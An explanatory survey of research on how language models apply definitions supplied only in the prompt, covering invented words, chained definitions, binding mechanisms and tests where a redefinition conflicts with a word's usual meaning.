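# How well language models use new definitions given only in the prompt

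## What it means to give a model a definition only in its prompt

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one short piece at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next piece well. Most of what it can do with the word "fear" or the sign "+" comes from that training. But people often need models to handle words, symbols and rules that training never covered, such as a firm's internal product codes, the rules of a new board game, or an object that a mathematician introduces at the start of a paper. They usually do this by writing the meaning into the prompt. An *in-context definition* is a statement of what a word, symbol or rule means that the model sees in its prompt but did not see in training.

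### Weights and prompt

A model can use information from its weights or its prompt. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay fixed while the model answers. The prompt is the text given to the model with a particular request. Adding a new concept to the weights requires *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a set of new texts that is small compared with the original training data. Adding the concept to the prompt only requires typing its definition, with no further training.

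The contrast began to matter in practice with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI described in 2020. Until then, a model typically needed fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more to do well on a new task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, left the weights unchanged and specified every task in the prompt, which is known as in-context learning. The prompt held an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), or an instruction with one solved example ("one-shot") or several dozen ("few-shot"). In one trial of an in-context definition, they gave GPT-3 the meaning of a made-up word once and had it use the word in a sentence.

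When a model answers a question, it processes the definition together with the question. The network turns every piece of the prompt into long lists of numbers, which shape each word of the answer. The weights don't change, so the next call starts from the same weights as if nobody had ever written the definition. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, so a program that continues a conversation has to send the whole conversation again with every request. A chatbot that seems to remember a definition from ten minutes ago has just received it again. Anthropic is testing a feature that keeps the conversation on its side between requests, for up to five minutes of silence, but it keeps the conversation as text, which the model still has to process each time.

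### Definition, demonstration, retrieval and discovery

Suppose someone invents an operator, ◇, with the rule a ◇ b = 3a − b. Then 4 ◇ 5 = 12 − 5 = 7, and 2 ◇ 1 = 6 − 1 = 5. An experimenter can make four different tasks from this rule and these two values.

| Task | What the prompt contains | Question | How to get the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a definition | a ◇ b = 3a − b | What is 6 ◇ 2? | Substitute into the rule: 18 − 2 = 16 |
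| Following demonstrations | 4 ◇ 5 = 7 and 2 ◇ 1 = 5 | What is 6 ◇ 2? | Carry on in the manner of the solved cases |
| Retrieving a fact | 4 ◇ 5 = 7 and 2 ◇ 1 = 5 | What is 4 ◇ 5? | Find the right line and copy the 7 |
| Discovering a rule | 4 ◇ 5 = 7 and 2 ◇ 1 = 5 | What does ◇ do? | Work out a rule that fits the values |

A model can easily seem to understand a definition when it is only retrieving text from the prompt. For example, it can copy the 7 without understanding ◇. When the prompt is a long document, the person writing the questions may not notice that the answers can all be copied from it. Questions that ask for a value not in the prompt avoid this problem.

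Demonstration and discovery both start from examples, and which one a prompt calls for depends on what the model can already do. The pairs "Japan, Tokyo" and "Chile, Santiago" are examples of a familiar task, so the model only has to recognise it. The operation ◇ is unfamiliar, so a model given only the two values has to find the rule before it can continue the pattern. The rule "add 3 to a and ignore b" fits those values as well as the definition does, since 4 + 3 = 7 and 2 + 3 = 5. For 6 ◇ 2, however, the definition gives 16 and this rule gives 9. An answer of 9 is therefore reasonable if the model saw only the demonstrations, but wrong if it was given the definition. Brown and colleagues left open, in a footnote, whether a model that follows a prompt learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from its training. The same question applies to definitions, and a good test has to address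 it.

Some evidence suggests that models internally handle a task differently when it is described in instructions than when it is demonstrated with examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, worked mainly with small open models from Meta's Llama family and about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They studied attention heads, the network components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They recorded each head's average activity while the model did a task correctly, inserted that activity into a run with an uninformative prompt, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. They did this once with solved examples and once with written instructions. The 20 most effective heads for examples and the 20 most effective for instructions had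 only 7 in common in the models with 3 billion weights and 4 in those with 8 billion.

This striking lack of overlap bears only indirectly on new definitions. Davidson and colleagues used familiar tasks and kept only prompts on which the model succeeded, so their experiment is about how a prompt triggers a skill the model already has.

Discovering a rule also seems to be harder for models than applying one they are given. On CL-bench, a test built on long documents full of unfamiliar material, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that models solved tasks with stated rules, facts or procedures about 6 percentage points more often than tasks built on raw data or simulations. Prompt length may explain some of the gap, because the harder tasks had longer prompts on average and every model did worse as prompts grew.

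### What a fair test needs

A correct answer after a definition doesn't prove that the model used the definition, because its training may already have covered the material. If ◇ were a standard symbol in some area of mathematics, the model could correctly answer 16 from what it learned in training. To rule this out, the test needs material absent from training. Dou and colleagues name three ways to get it: invent it (such as the legal system of a fictional country), alter something real, or use something so obscure or recent that training data barely contain it.

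Invented material looks the safest of the three. *WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) made words such as "plest" by chaining three-letter sequences that occur in English, so they look like real words but aren't. With altered material, the model has already learned a meaning for the original in training, its *prior meaning*, and a failure may come from interference by that meaning rather than a weak grasp of the new one. Using obscure material means guessing what is in a training set that outsiders usually cannot inspect. All three also become less reliable once a test is public, because later models may train on it.

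Even a test of new definitions has to rely on some background knowledge. In *KOR-Bench*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) use the term "knowledge orthogonality" for the aim that the answer should depend on the stated rule, while background knowledge only helps with the reasoning. One part of their test has 25 rules for new mathematical operators, much like ◇, with ten questions on each. These questions require both ordinary arithmetic and the stated rule.

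A *no-context control*, which is the same test with the definition removed, directly checks whether a model's answers depend on the definition. If a model answers 16 to "What is 6 ◇ 2?" without being given the rule, the answer came from somewhere else. The control can detect leaks from training and clues in the question itself, such as a multiple-choice item with only one sensible option. A typical item in WinoDict is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they plested violence", with "to plest" defined as to be scared of something. The model has to decide whether "they" are the councilmen or the demonstrators, so blind guessing scores 50%. When Eisenschlos and colleagues left the invented words undefined, PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time, scored 52.0% and 51.9% on the two halves of the test. On CL-bench, where models write out full answers and guessing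 hardly helps, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks without the documents.

The control also provides a baseline. PaLM scored 78.6% on the half of WinoDict that includes the councilmen example when the prompt contained the definitions and five solved examples. That is about 27 points above its score with no definition, a more modest result than the raw score suggests.

A model that gets 6 ◇ 2 wrong may be bad at using definitions or bad at arithmetic. The experimenter can tell which by also asking for 3 × 6 − 2, the same problem in familiar notation. In WinoDict, the familiar version is the original sentence, with "feared" in place of "plested". PaLM scored 95.6% on the originals, so the new words appear to lower its score by 17 points.

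This probably overstates the drop in score from relying on a definition given only in the prompt. The original sentences had been public for years, and the model may have seen some of them in training. The definition also adds clutter to the prompt. When Eisenschlos and colleagues added the unneeded definition to the original sentences, the score fell to 93.8% with the definition after the sentence and to 85.5% with the definition before it. The 78.6% came from prompts with the definition after the sentence, so the fairer comparison is with 93.8%, which makes the drop about 15 points.

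The hardest possibility to rule out is that the model recognises an old concept under its new name. If a new word is defined as "to be scared of", a model could replace it with "fear" and solve the familiar problem. It would still have read the definition, but this substitution doesn't work for concepts that have no existing name, and new mathematics and new rule systems contain many of these. A test can guard against the substitution by defining things that no single familiar term covers. The operator ◇ partly meets this condition, because 3a − b is not a standard operation with a name. If ◇ had been defined as a + b, a model could have treated it as a plus sign.

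Eisenschlos and colleagues ran a small pilot to test whether PaLM relies on finding an existing synonym for the invented word. They wrote twenty items around meanings that English has no single word for, such as the Spanish "estrenar", to wear a piece of clothing for the first time, and gave each meaning an invented word. PaLM scored 76.0%, about as well as on the main test. With each item worth 5 points, this is weak evidence by itself, but another result also suggests that PaLM was not relying on synonyms. When the prompt gave a synonym for the invented word instead of a definition, PaLM's score rose from 78.6% to 88.4%. If the model had already been finding the synonym itself, supplying it should not have helped nearly so much.

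### Trees of model calls

Some schemes for solving hard problems would depend almost entirely on in-context definitions. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research organisation Ought, asks whether people or machines can solve difficult problems by combining small contributions from workers who see little context and do not know the big picture. For example, a person with 15 minutes to answer a question could hand parts of it to 100 fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes and 100 assistants of their own. The result is a *factored cognition tree*, and each worker in it is a *node*. The idealised form is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2018), describes a human with access to a machine that answers each question exactly as that same human would answer it with access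 to the machine. The human consults a copy, who can consult a further copy, and so on without limit. Christiano offered this as a precise way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", to help keep AI systems in line with what people want. People can build a limited tree with a model call at each node, though not an unlimited tree of perfect copies.

Some ordinary software already runs trees of roughly this shape. Claude can hand part of a job to a "subagent", a separate instance of the model, and subagents can start subagents of their own. According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent normally starts with a fresh conversation, receives only one piece of prompt text from its parent, and returns only its final message. The exception is a "fork", which copies the parent's conversation so far. The prompt may name files for the subagent to open. The corresponding device in Ought's *A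 taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* is the pointer, a reference that a worker can open or pass on unread. Without pointers, workers have to pass every piece of information to each other explicitly.

Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, sketched how HCH might attack a mathematical conjecture: the top node decides that lemmas A, B and C would suffice, a second node splits A into smaller lemmas, and a third proves one of those. If the conjecture is about a newly defined object, the third node knows nothing about that object except the definition in its message, if the message includes one. Any skill it gains with the definition during the proof is lost when it returns its answer, and the node working on the neighbouring lemma has to start from the definition again.

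Another commenter, cousin_it, asked what a tree could do with ten levels, ten questions per node and one day of thinking per worker, a little over a billion working days in total. Christiano guessed that it was "in the ballpark" of going from no calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could use pointers. He granted that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. In reply, cousin_it said that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

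This objection from cousin_it is serious for trees of people, because people learn calculus over months of practice and no worker in the tree has months. The closest equivalent for a model is fine-tuning, which changes the weights, but a node has only fixed weights and a message. If a model reasons far better with new material after being fine-tuned on it than with the definitions in its prompt, then a tree of such nodes lacks something that adding more nodes may never supply. If the prompt works about as well, the objection is much weaker against trees of models.

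## Using invented words after reading their definitions

The simplest test is to define a made-up word in the prompt and ask the model for a sentence that uses it. Brown and colleagues tried this with GPT-3, starting the prompt with an example they had completed themselves, for a small furry animal called a "whatpu". They then defined five more words in one sitting, had GPT-3 write a sentence for each, and published every result. For "Gigamuru", defined as a type of Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote that the narrator had received one as a gift from an uncle and loved to play it at home.

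Brown and colleagues fairly judged all five sentences correct or at least plausible, but a model that had picked up only each word's broad category could have written most of them. A "Burringo" is a car with very fast acceleration, but GPT-3's sentence, in which the narrator's father drives one to work every day, would fit any car. The most revealing case is probably "to screeg", which means to swing a sword at something, because GPT-3 also had to inflect the word. It wrote that "we screeghed at each other" for several minutes and then went out for ice cream. The past tense is recognisable despite a stray "h", but GPT-3 could have taken the "at" from the definition.

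A weaker model can fail on the same prompts. In *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024), OPT, an open model based on GPT-3's design, repeated one word's definition instead of using the word, and for another word it repeated the solved example. DeBERTa, a different type of model, mostly wrote fitting sentences. In both studies, someone had to judge the sentences by reading them, and there was no score to compare across models.

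### WinoDict

Each WinoDict puzzle has one right answer, so a model's answers can be scored. Eisenschlos and colleagues started from Winograd puzzles, which come in pairs of sentences that differ in a single word. In the sentence about the councilmen, "they" refers to the councilmen if the text reads "feared violence" and to the demonstrators if it reads "advocated violence". The researchers replaced the differing word with an invented one, adding a suitable ending, and gave it the original word's definition from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. For example, "advocated" became "sparned", where "to sparn" means to publicly recommend or support. The two sentences are otherwise identical, so a model that ignores the definitions has no basis for choosing between the answers. After dropping unsuitable pairs, the researchers had 180 puzzles from the original Winograd collection and 316 from WinoGrande,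 a larger collection whose makers had filtered out puzzles in which word associations gave away the answer.

The model doesn't write an answer to these puzzles. A program puts each candidate in place of the pronoun and looks up how probable the model finds the rest of the text:

score = ln P(y | x, o₁) − ln P(y | x, o₂)

Here x is the text before the pronoun, o₁ is "the city councilmen", o₂ is "the demonstrators", and y is everything after the pronoun. A positive score counts as choosing the councilmen. In the main experiments, y was "plested violence" followed by the definition of "to plest".

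The definition comes after the sentence that uses the invented word. A language model of this kind reads from left to right, so it assigns a probability to "plested violence" before it reaches the definition. The definition can therefore affect the score only through the probability of its own words. The model gets the puzzle right if it assigns a higher probability to "to be scared of" when the councilmen plested violence than when the demonstrators did. This is closer to checking whether a definition suits a sentence than to applying a definition one has just read. Eisenschlos and colleagues also tried the more natural order, with the definition first, but chose to put it last because that gave the best scores.

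| Condition (five solved examples unless stated) | Winograd puzzles | WinoGrande puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B, definition after the sentence | 78.6% | 68.5% |
| The same, without solved examples | 65.9% | 60.3% |
| PaLM 540B, definition before the sentence | 72.2% | 62.7% |
| PaLM 540B, synonym after the sentence | 88.4% | 78.2% |
| PaLM 540B, synonym before the sentence | 74.1% | 60.5% |
| PaLM 540B, no definition | 52.0% | 51.9% |
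| PaLM 540B, original puzzles | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Largest GPT-3, definition after the sentence | 72.9% | 61.3% |
| People, definition given, no solved examples | 91.7% | 83.3% |

When the definition came first, PaLM scored 72.2% on the Winograd puzzles with the invented word, about 13 points below its 85.5% on the original sentences preceded by the same definitions. The drop was similar in the other order, at 15 points, so the odd scoring doesn't seem to have caused it.

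People found the invented words harder too. The human figures come from ten volunteers, who did not have to be native speakers, and 15 sentences. Different people in an earlier study scored 96.5% and 94.0% on the original puzzles, so the invented words lowered human scores by roughly 5 and 11 points, compared with 17 on each collection for PaLM. The comparison is rough because there were so few volunteers, but some of PaLM's drop is probably due to the difficulty of the task rather than a weakness in the model.

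These scores are outdated because they come from 2022 models, which did not reason in writing before answering. Even among those models, size made a large difference. PaLM with 8 billion parameters scored 59.1% and 52.4% with five solved examples, not far above guessing.

The finding about long definitions may have held up better. Eisenschlos and colleagues sorted the puzzles by definition length and found that PaLM's accuracy on the quarter with the longest definitions was lower by 12% in relative terms on the Winograd puzzles and by 5% on WinoGrande. The invented word's part of speech, its likeness to English, its likeness to the word it replaced, and the number of pieces the model splits it into showed no clear effect. The length of the definition therefore seems to matter more than these features of the word. However, this is only a correlation, and words with long dictionary entries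 may also be harder. The average definition was only about 14 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and many definitions in mathematics or law are several times that length.

### Is the model only finding a familiar word?

In the table, PaLM does clearly better with synonyms than with definitions only when the hint comes after the sentence. With the hint first, a synonym gave 74.1% against 72.2% for a definition, and on WinoGrande the synonym did slightly worse. With the hint last, the model was predicting the words of the hint itself, and a single common word may be easier to predict than a dictionary phrase. The higher score with synonyms is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that PaLM was simply turning "to be scared of" back into "fear".

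The small pilot with concepts that have no single English word is therefore more important as evidence. GPT-3, like PaLM, scored nearly as well on it as on the main Winograd puzzles (68.0% against 72.9%). But the pilot's items were handwritten and weren't filtered as WinoGrande's puzzles were. Some can also be solved with only half the definition. For example, one invented word stood for the Filipino "gigil", a feeling of overwhelming cuteness, and the model had to decide whether a man who finds some lizards very gigil loves or hates reptiles. It could answer correctly knowing only that the word describes something pleasant.

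So PaLM probably did not depend on finding a single familiar word to replace the invented one, but it could still have substituted a familiar phrase. A test can rule that out by using definitions whose own terms are new.

### Definitions that depend on other definitions

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built a test called PrOntoQA from made-up categories. A puzzle might state that every wumpus is a tumpus, that tumpuses are bright, that every tumpus is a numpus, and that Fae is a wumpus, and then ask whether Fae is bright. The category words have no familiar equivalents, so the model has to reason from one statement to the next. Each of these steps is called a "hop". Saparov and He generated 400 puzzles for each setting, with one, three or five hops, and put eight solved examples with written reasoning in every prompt. Because the sentences follow a simple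 grammar, a program could convert the model's reasoning into logic and check each step.

Only the strongest GPT-3 model tested in September 2022 did better than chance. It handled one and three hops quite well, but fell to chance at five hops when the statements were in the reverse of the order in which the proof needs them. It could usually apply single statements correctly, and in the five-hop puzzles with invented categories, 93.2% of its steps followed strictly from what came before. Failed proofs typically first went wrong with a valid but useless step, such as writing "Fae is a numpus" in the puzzle above, when the question is about brightness. The model often then continued along the wrong branch without returning to the right one.

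The task was easier when the puzzle used real categories, such as cats, carnivores and mammals, and agreed with the real world. Accuracy then did not fall between three and five hops, because the model could skip links it had learned in training. The model did slightly worse with false statements about real categories than with invented categories, a first sign that prior meanings interfere.

Laws define terms through other terms in much the same way. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023), a program wrote short statutes made entirely of nonsense terms. One of them contains these three definitions:

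- Section 1001(a): "bowlery" means any waitormenteed or any kiterrupider.
- Section 1001(b)(1): "waitormenteed" means any redeba or any dischieviders.
- Section 1001(b)(2): "redeba" means any ersubs or any pushotyptopses.

Suppose that Nicholas is a pushotyptopses. Section (b)(2) makes him a redeba. Every redeba is a waitormenteed under (b)(1), so he is also a waitormenteed, and therefore a bowlery under (a). The other half of the statute defines "kiterrupider" in the same branching way, and its section (c)(2) says that a "bruselers" is any legimetar or any exematess. Section (c)(2) doesn't apply to Nicholas, because he is neither of those and no definition makes him one.

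In one case involving a statute with invented words, GPT-3 quoted the definition of "redeba" correctly and correctly observed that Nicholas fits it, but said the definition was in section (c)(2) when it was in (b)(2). In another case, it restated all three definitions of a smaller statute correctly and then drew a conclusion that contradicted them.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues varied how many definitions the longest chain contains (depth) and how many alternatives each definition lists (width). Without solved examples, GPT-3 was right 78% of the time on the smallest statutes, which had a depth and width of two. This fell to 69% when each definition listed four alternatives. GPT-3 did about as well with random labels such as "m55" as with pronounceable nonsense words. Rewriting the statute as plain numbered sentences changed almost nothing, so the legal layout did not cause the errors.

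In 9,000 runs with nonsense words, GPT-3 wrongly said that a provision applied 2,204 times, and wrongly said that it did not apply only 61 times. Half of the questions had the answer "no", and on those GPT-3 did about as well as a coin toss, while on the "yes" questions it was almost always right. The overall accuracy of 78% does not show this difference. Adding two solved questions to the prompt, one answered "yes" and one "no", raised accuracy on the smallest statutes to 100%. The errors were therefore probably due to a default to "yes" or a misunderstanding of "applicable", rather than an inability to follow the definitions. Even with the solved questions, GPT-3 still made errors on longer chains of definitions. At depth three, it scored 87% with two alternatives per definition and 81% with three.

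### What has changed with reasoning models

PrOntoQA has been rerun on models that reason at length before answering, but WinoDict and the nonsense statutes seem not to have been, at least in published work. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) gave 300 PrOntoQA puzzles to leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025. The 2023 models usually answered only "True" or "False" unless the prompt asked for reasoning, and they did worst when it didn't. The 2024 models mostly reasoned step by step without being asked, which accounts for nearly all of their advantage over the 2023 models. Of the June 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both trained to reason before answering, scored close to perfect.

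McGinness and Baumgartner used false statements about real categories and added irrelevant sentences, which is if anything harder than using invented categories. False statements no longer seem to be much of an obstacle in themselves. On another deduction test, *JustLogic* (2025), the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini did no worse when the right conclusion was false in the real world. But McGinness and Baumgartner's rerun covered only one to three hops, a range that GPT-3 already handled fairly well in 2022 when given solved examples. Longer chains need a new test, since the released PrOntoQA data stop at four or five hops. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) had to replace part of the generator and increase the number of category names from 17 to 624 to extend the puzzles to 64 hops.

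*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on long chains of definitions. Prolog is a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. A typical rule is that p holds of X and Y if q holds of Y and X and s holds of X. The names p, q and s are arbitrary, and no name has more than one rule, so a name's rule works as its definition. The task is to determine whether a statement follows from the program, and guessing scores 50%.

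Eight reasoning models were nearly perfect on shallow programs, but most approached chance beyond depth 10. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as the best models until depth 12, then dropped sharply and ended near chance at depth 22. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20. Both companies have since released successors to these models.

In a program of depth 20, the model has to check many more than 20 rules, because most rules have two or more conditions, each with its own rule. The deepest programs are about 62,000 tokens long, and every line matters. They are far larger than anything in PrOntoQA or the nonsense statutes, so a model could fail on them and still use a handful of new definitions very well.

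Depth and length grow together in these programs, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran a second experiment with four open models. They kept the program at about 2,600 tokens, only a few pages, and varied the depth of the question. Accuracy fell from 85.5% for questions about a stated fact to 68% at depth 10. The same models had scored 99% on such stated-fact questions when the program contained little besides the fact. Longer chains of definitions and more surrounding text therefore both reduce accuracy, by comparable amounts.

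As programs grow, several of the newer models increasingly answer that the statement cannot be proved, and none defaults to "yes" as GPT-3 did. At depth 22, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly called 97 of the 100 provable statements unprovable. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 statements at that depth, but its reasoning summaries identified the missing fact for only 34 of them. In many other cases it gave no reasons or cited as missing something that could be proved, so some of its correct answers were luck.

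An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves the largest of these programs in half a second. McGinness and Baumgartner had models with fewer than 15 billion weights translate PrOntoQA puzzles into a standard logical form, then passed the result to Z3, a program that checks logical formulas. The small models with Z3 were nearly perfect and used about a fifth as much computation as the much larger DeepSeek R1. Even small models can evidently restate definitions exactly, and a conventional program can then chain them together. This only works for definitions precise enough to translate, so it would not work for one like "a feeling of overwhelming cuteness".

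### How a model connects a word with its definition

If a prompt defines both "to plest" and "to sparn", the model has to track which meaning belongs to which word. Psychologists call this the binding problem. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied a simple case, mainly in a version of Meta's LLaMA with 30 billion weights. In the prompt, they told the model that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then asked where one of them lives.

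They found that the network adds a kind of tag to both members of a pair. The numbers it computes at each word are roughly a sum:

- at Alice: (Alice) + (person tag 0)
- at France: (France) + (country tag 0)
- at Bob: (Bob) + (person tag 1)
- at Thailand: (Thailand) + (country tag 1)

Each part is a vector, which is a long list of numbers. To answer a question about Bob, the network searches for the country whose tag matches his.

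To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between country tag 1 and country tag 0 by averaging over many prompts, so that the countries cancelled out. To swap the countries' tags, they added this difference at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand", leaving the prompt unchanged. Before the swap, the model answered 99% of questions about the first person and 100% about the second correctly. Afterwards, its accuracy fell to 0% and 3%, because it now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the people's tags as well brought accuracy back to 97% and 99%. Adding random vectors of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence for the theory, which predicts both the change in the answers and its reversal.

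The tags also seem to be general-purpose. In prompts with three pairs, the capitals task's own tags gave 88% accuracy on that task, tags from a task about fruits gave 80%, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and random vectors gave about 31%. The effect was stronger in larger models, but one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

A model may tie "plest" to its definition in the same way, but Feng and Steinhardt mostly paired names with single words. Tags from their one task with attributes several tokens long transferred poorly, at 47%. They also found that the model mixes up tags that are too similar, which could make a long glossary harder to use than a short one. This might also explain why GPT-3 did worse on wider statutes, but their prompts had only two or three pairs each, too few to show it.

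Later work suggests that the tags may record something like each item's position in the text. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) used prompts about things in boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M. Part of the network's activity mainly encoded whether an item came first, second or third, and altering that part changed which item the model retrieved.

A model can do a single lookup by finding a matching tag, but to follow a chain of definitions it must start the second lookup from the result of the first. Models that have had only their original training are surprisingly bad at this. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion weights on birth years. In the harder version of the task, the model had to follow a link in the text before retrieving the year, and guessing scored about 33%. Most models stayed within 5 points of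 that. Only the largest reached about 50%, and it lost most of this advantage when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. A model that reasons in writing can avoid the problem by writing down the first result, so that the second step is also a single lookup. This probably explains much of why o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do so well on PrOntoQA.

A model may also represent a whole structure from its prompt without being able to do much with it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned everyday words to the cells of a grid and showed the model only a long random walk across it, so that each word was followed by one of its neighbours. As the walk continued, the model's internal representations of neighbouring words became more similar until they mirrored the grid's layout, as Park and colleagues had found in 2025.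 The four open models tested could then continue the walk well. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word at the start of their reply, even though their internal representations matched the grid just as well.

The models did no better with a new task. Lepori and colleagues gave them examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the word two cells below it in a grid, and asked them to apply it to another case. The open models reached about 40% accuracy on a 16-word grid and generally did poorly in other tests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

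In this test, the models had to discover where the words were. When Lepori and colleagues defined the grid by listing every word's coordinates, some open models scored above 75% on the smaller grid, and the two Gemini models they tried had essentially perfect scores. These models could learn the rule from examples and apply it to a layout they had just read, but they could not reliably use a layout that the prompt only implied. Anyone who wants a model to work with a new structure should therefore write it out, even if the examples already determine it.

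## Following a definition that contradicts a word's usual meaning

Eisenschlos and colleagues used invented words in WinoDict, so the model had learned no earlier meaning in training that could conflict with the definition. Contracts, manuals and programs mostly redefine familiar words. For example, *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) discusses a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Anyone who reads the word in its usual sense will think the clause also covers a similar name that isn't on the list.

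A new definition has to compete with the word's usual meaning, which a great many training sentences support, while the prompt may state the new one only once.

### Larger models once did worse

The best-known test of this conflict is Redefine, which came out of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow, described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). Redefine has 1,244 items. A typical one begins "Redefine π as 462" and asks for the first digit of π. The model's answer is whichever of "4" and "3" it assigns the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. People who checked a sample of the items agreed with the answer key every time.

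Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the task on PaLM at four sizes, from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters:

| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefinition and question only | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| With one solved example | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| With one solved example that shows its reasoning | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

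Without an example, the largest model scored below chance, so it chose the old meaning more often than the new one. McKenzie and colleagues found that the largest model did worse than the smallest in every series of models they tried. They suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training when the prompt contradicts it.

Wei and colleagues offer a different explanation for the prize tasks in general. Each task contains an easier "distractor task", in this case answering with the usual meaning. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large enough models can ignore it. If so, the smallest model should score about 50% on Redefine, but it scored 71.5%. McKenzie and colleagues' account fits this result better. A model that has barely learned that π begins with 3 has little to override, and it may pick "4" just because "462" is in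 the prompt.

A single solved example raised the largest model's score by 25 points, even though the redefinitions stayed the same. The model could evidently apply many of them once it had seen what kind of answer was wanted. Some items don't make that clear. In one, the model must view "998+109" as text and give its first digit, which is 9 if the model follows the instruction and 1 if it does the sum.

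A test with computer code gave far worse results. In Python, the built-in function `len` returns the length of something and `print` displays it. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two names. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) put a swap like this before each of 1,000 functions from public code. The model had to choose between the original function body, which the swap had made wrong, and a corrected body with the two names exchanged.

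Every model the researchers scored by probability always gave the wrong body a higher probability than the correct one. In two families trained mainly on ordinary text, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3, the margin was wider for the larger models. The researchers couldn't obtain probabilities from the chat models of 2023, so they showed each model both programs and asked which was correct. Anthropic's Claude models were right 10 to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time.

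The swap is probably harder than Redefine because two familiar names exchange meanings while all the surrounding code still suggests their usual ones. It has some practical relevance, since some popular Python libraries redefine built-in names.

### How recent models do on Redefine

More recently, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, reran nine of the prize tasks on three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On Redefine, o3 and o4-mini did about equally well however long they reasoned, and Claude Sonnet 4 did better with more reasoning. Longer reasoning did lower accuracy on other tasks the researchers built. They varied the length of the reasoning but not the size of the model, so the retest doesn't show whether larger models still do worse.

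In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave well-known physical constants and units of measure new values. Larger models performed worse and were more confident in their wrong answers. The prompt style and answer format affected the results, but neither stopped models from falling back on the values they had memorised.

The best models of late 2026 almost always follow the redefinitions in the original Redefine items. Wu and Xiao tested three models on all 1,244 items. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the redefinition on 99.8% of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinition as a control, both OpenAI models gave the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so their high scores do depend on the redefinition. However, the test is public, so its items could have leaked into training data.

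Larger models used to do worse on this task, but GPT-6 Astra does not follow that pattern. DeepSeek's model scored 63.0%, so a recent model can still do badly on it. The original items offer only two answers, and if the test kept that format, guessing would score about 50%.

### Measuring interference behind a right answer

Even when a model answers correctly, a word's old meaning can make the right answer less probable than it would otherwise be. Wang (2026) measured this effect in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* with a design based on the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. They are slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink.

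Each item has a familiar word, a new meaning for it (the target), and a word that goes with its old meaning (the distractor). In one item these are "doctor", "forest" and "hospital". The conflict prompt says that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to complete the phrase "a word related to 'doctor' is". The neutral prompt is the same, except that a word with only weak associations, such as "class", replaces "doctor" in both places. The target and the distractor do not change. For each prompt, Wang computed a margin:

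margin = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

The interference is the difference between the two prompts, with the neutral margin averaged over six neutral words:

interference = neutral margin − conflict margin

The neutral prompt is needed because "forest" and "hospital" may differ in probability for reasons unrelated to doctors, such as how common each word is. Those differences appear with both prompts, so the subtraction largely cancels them.

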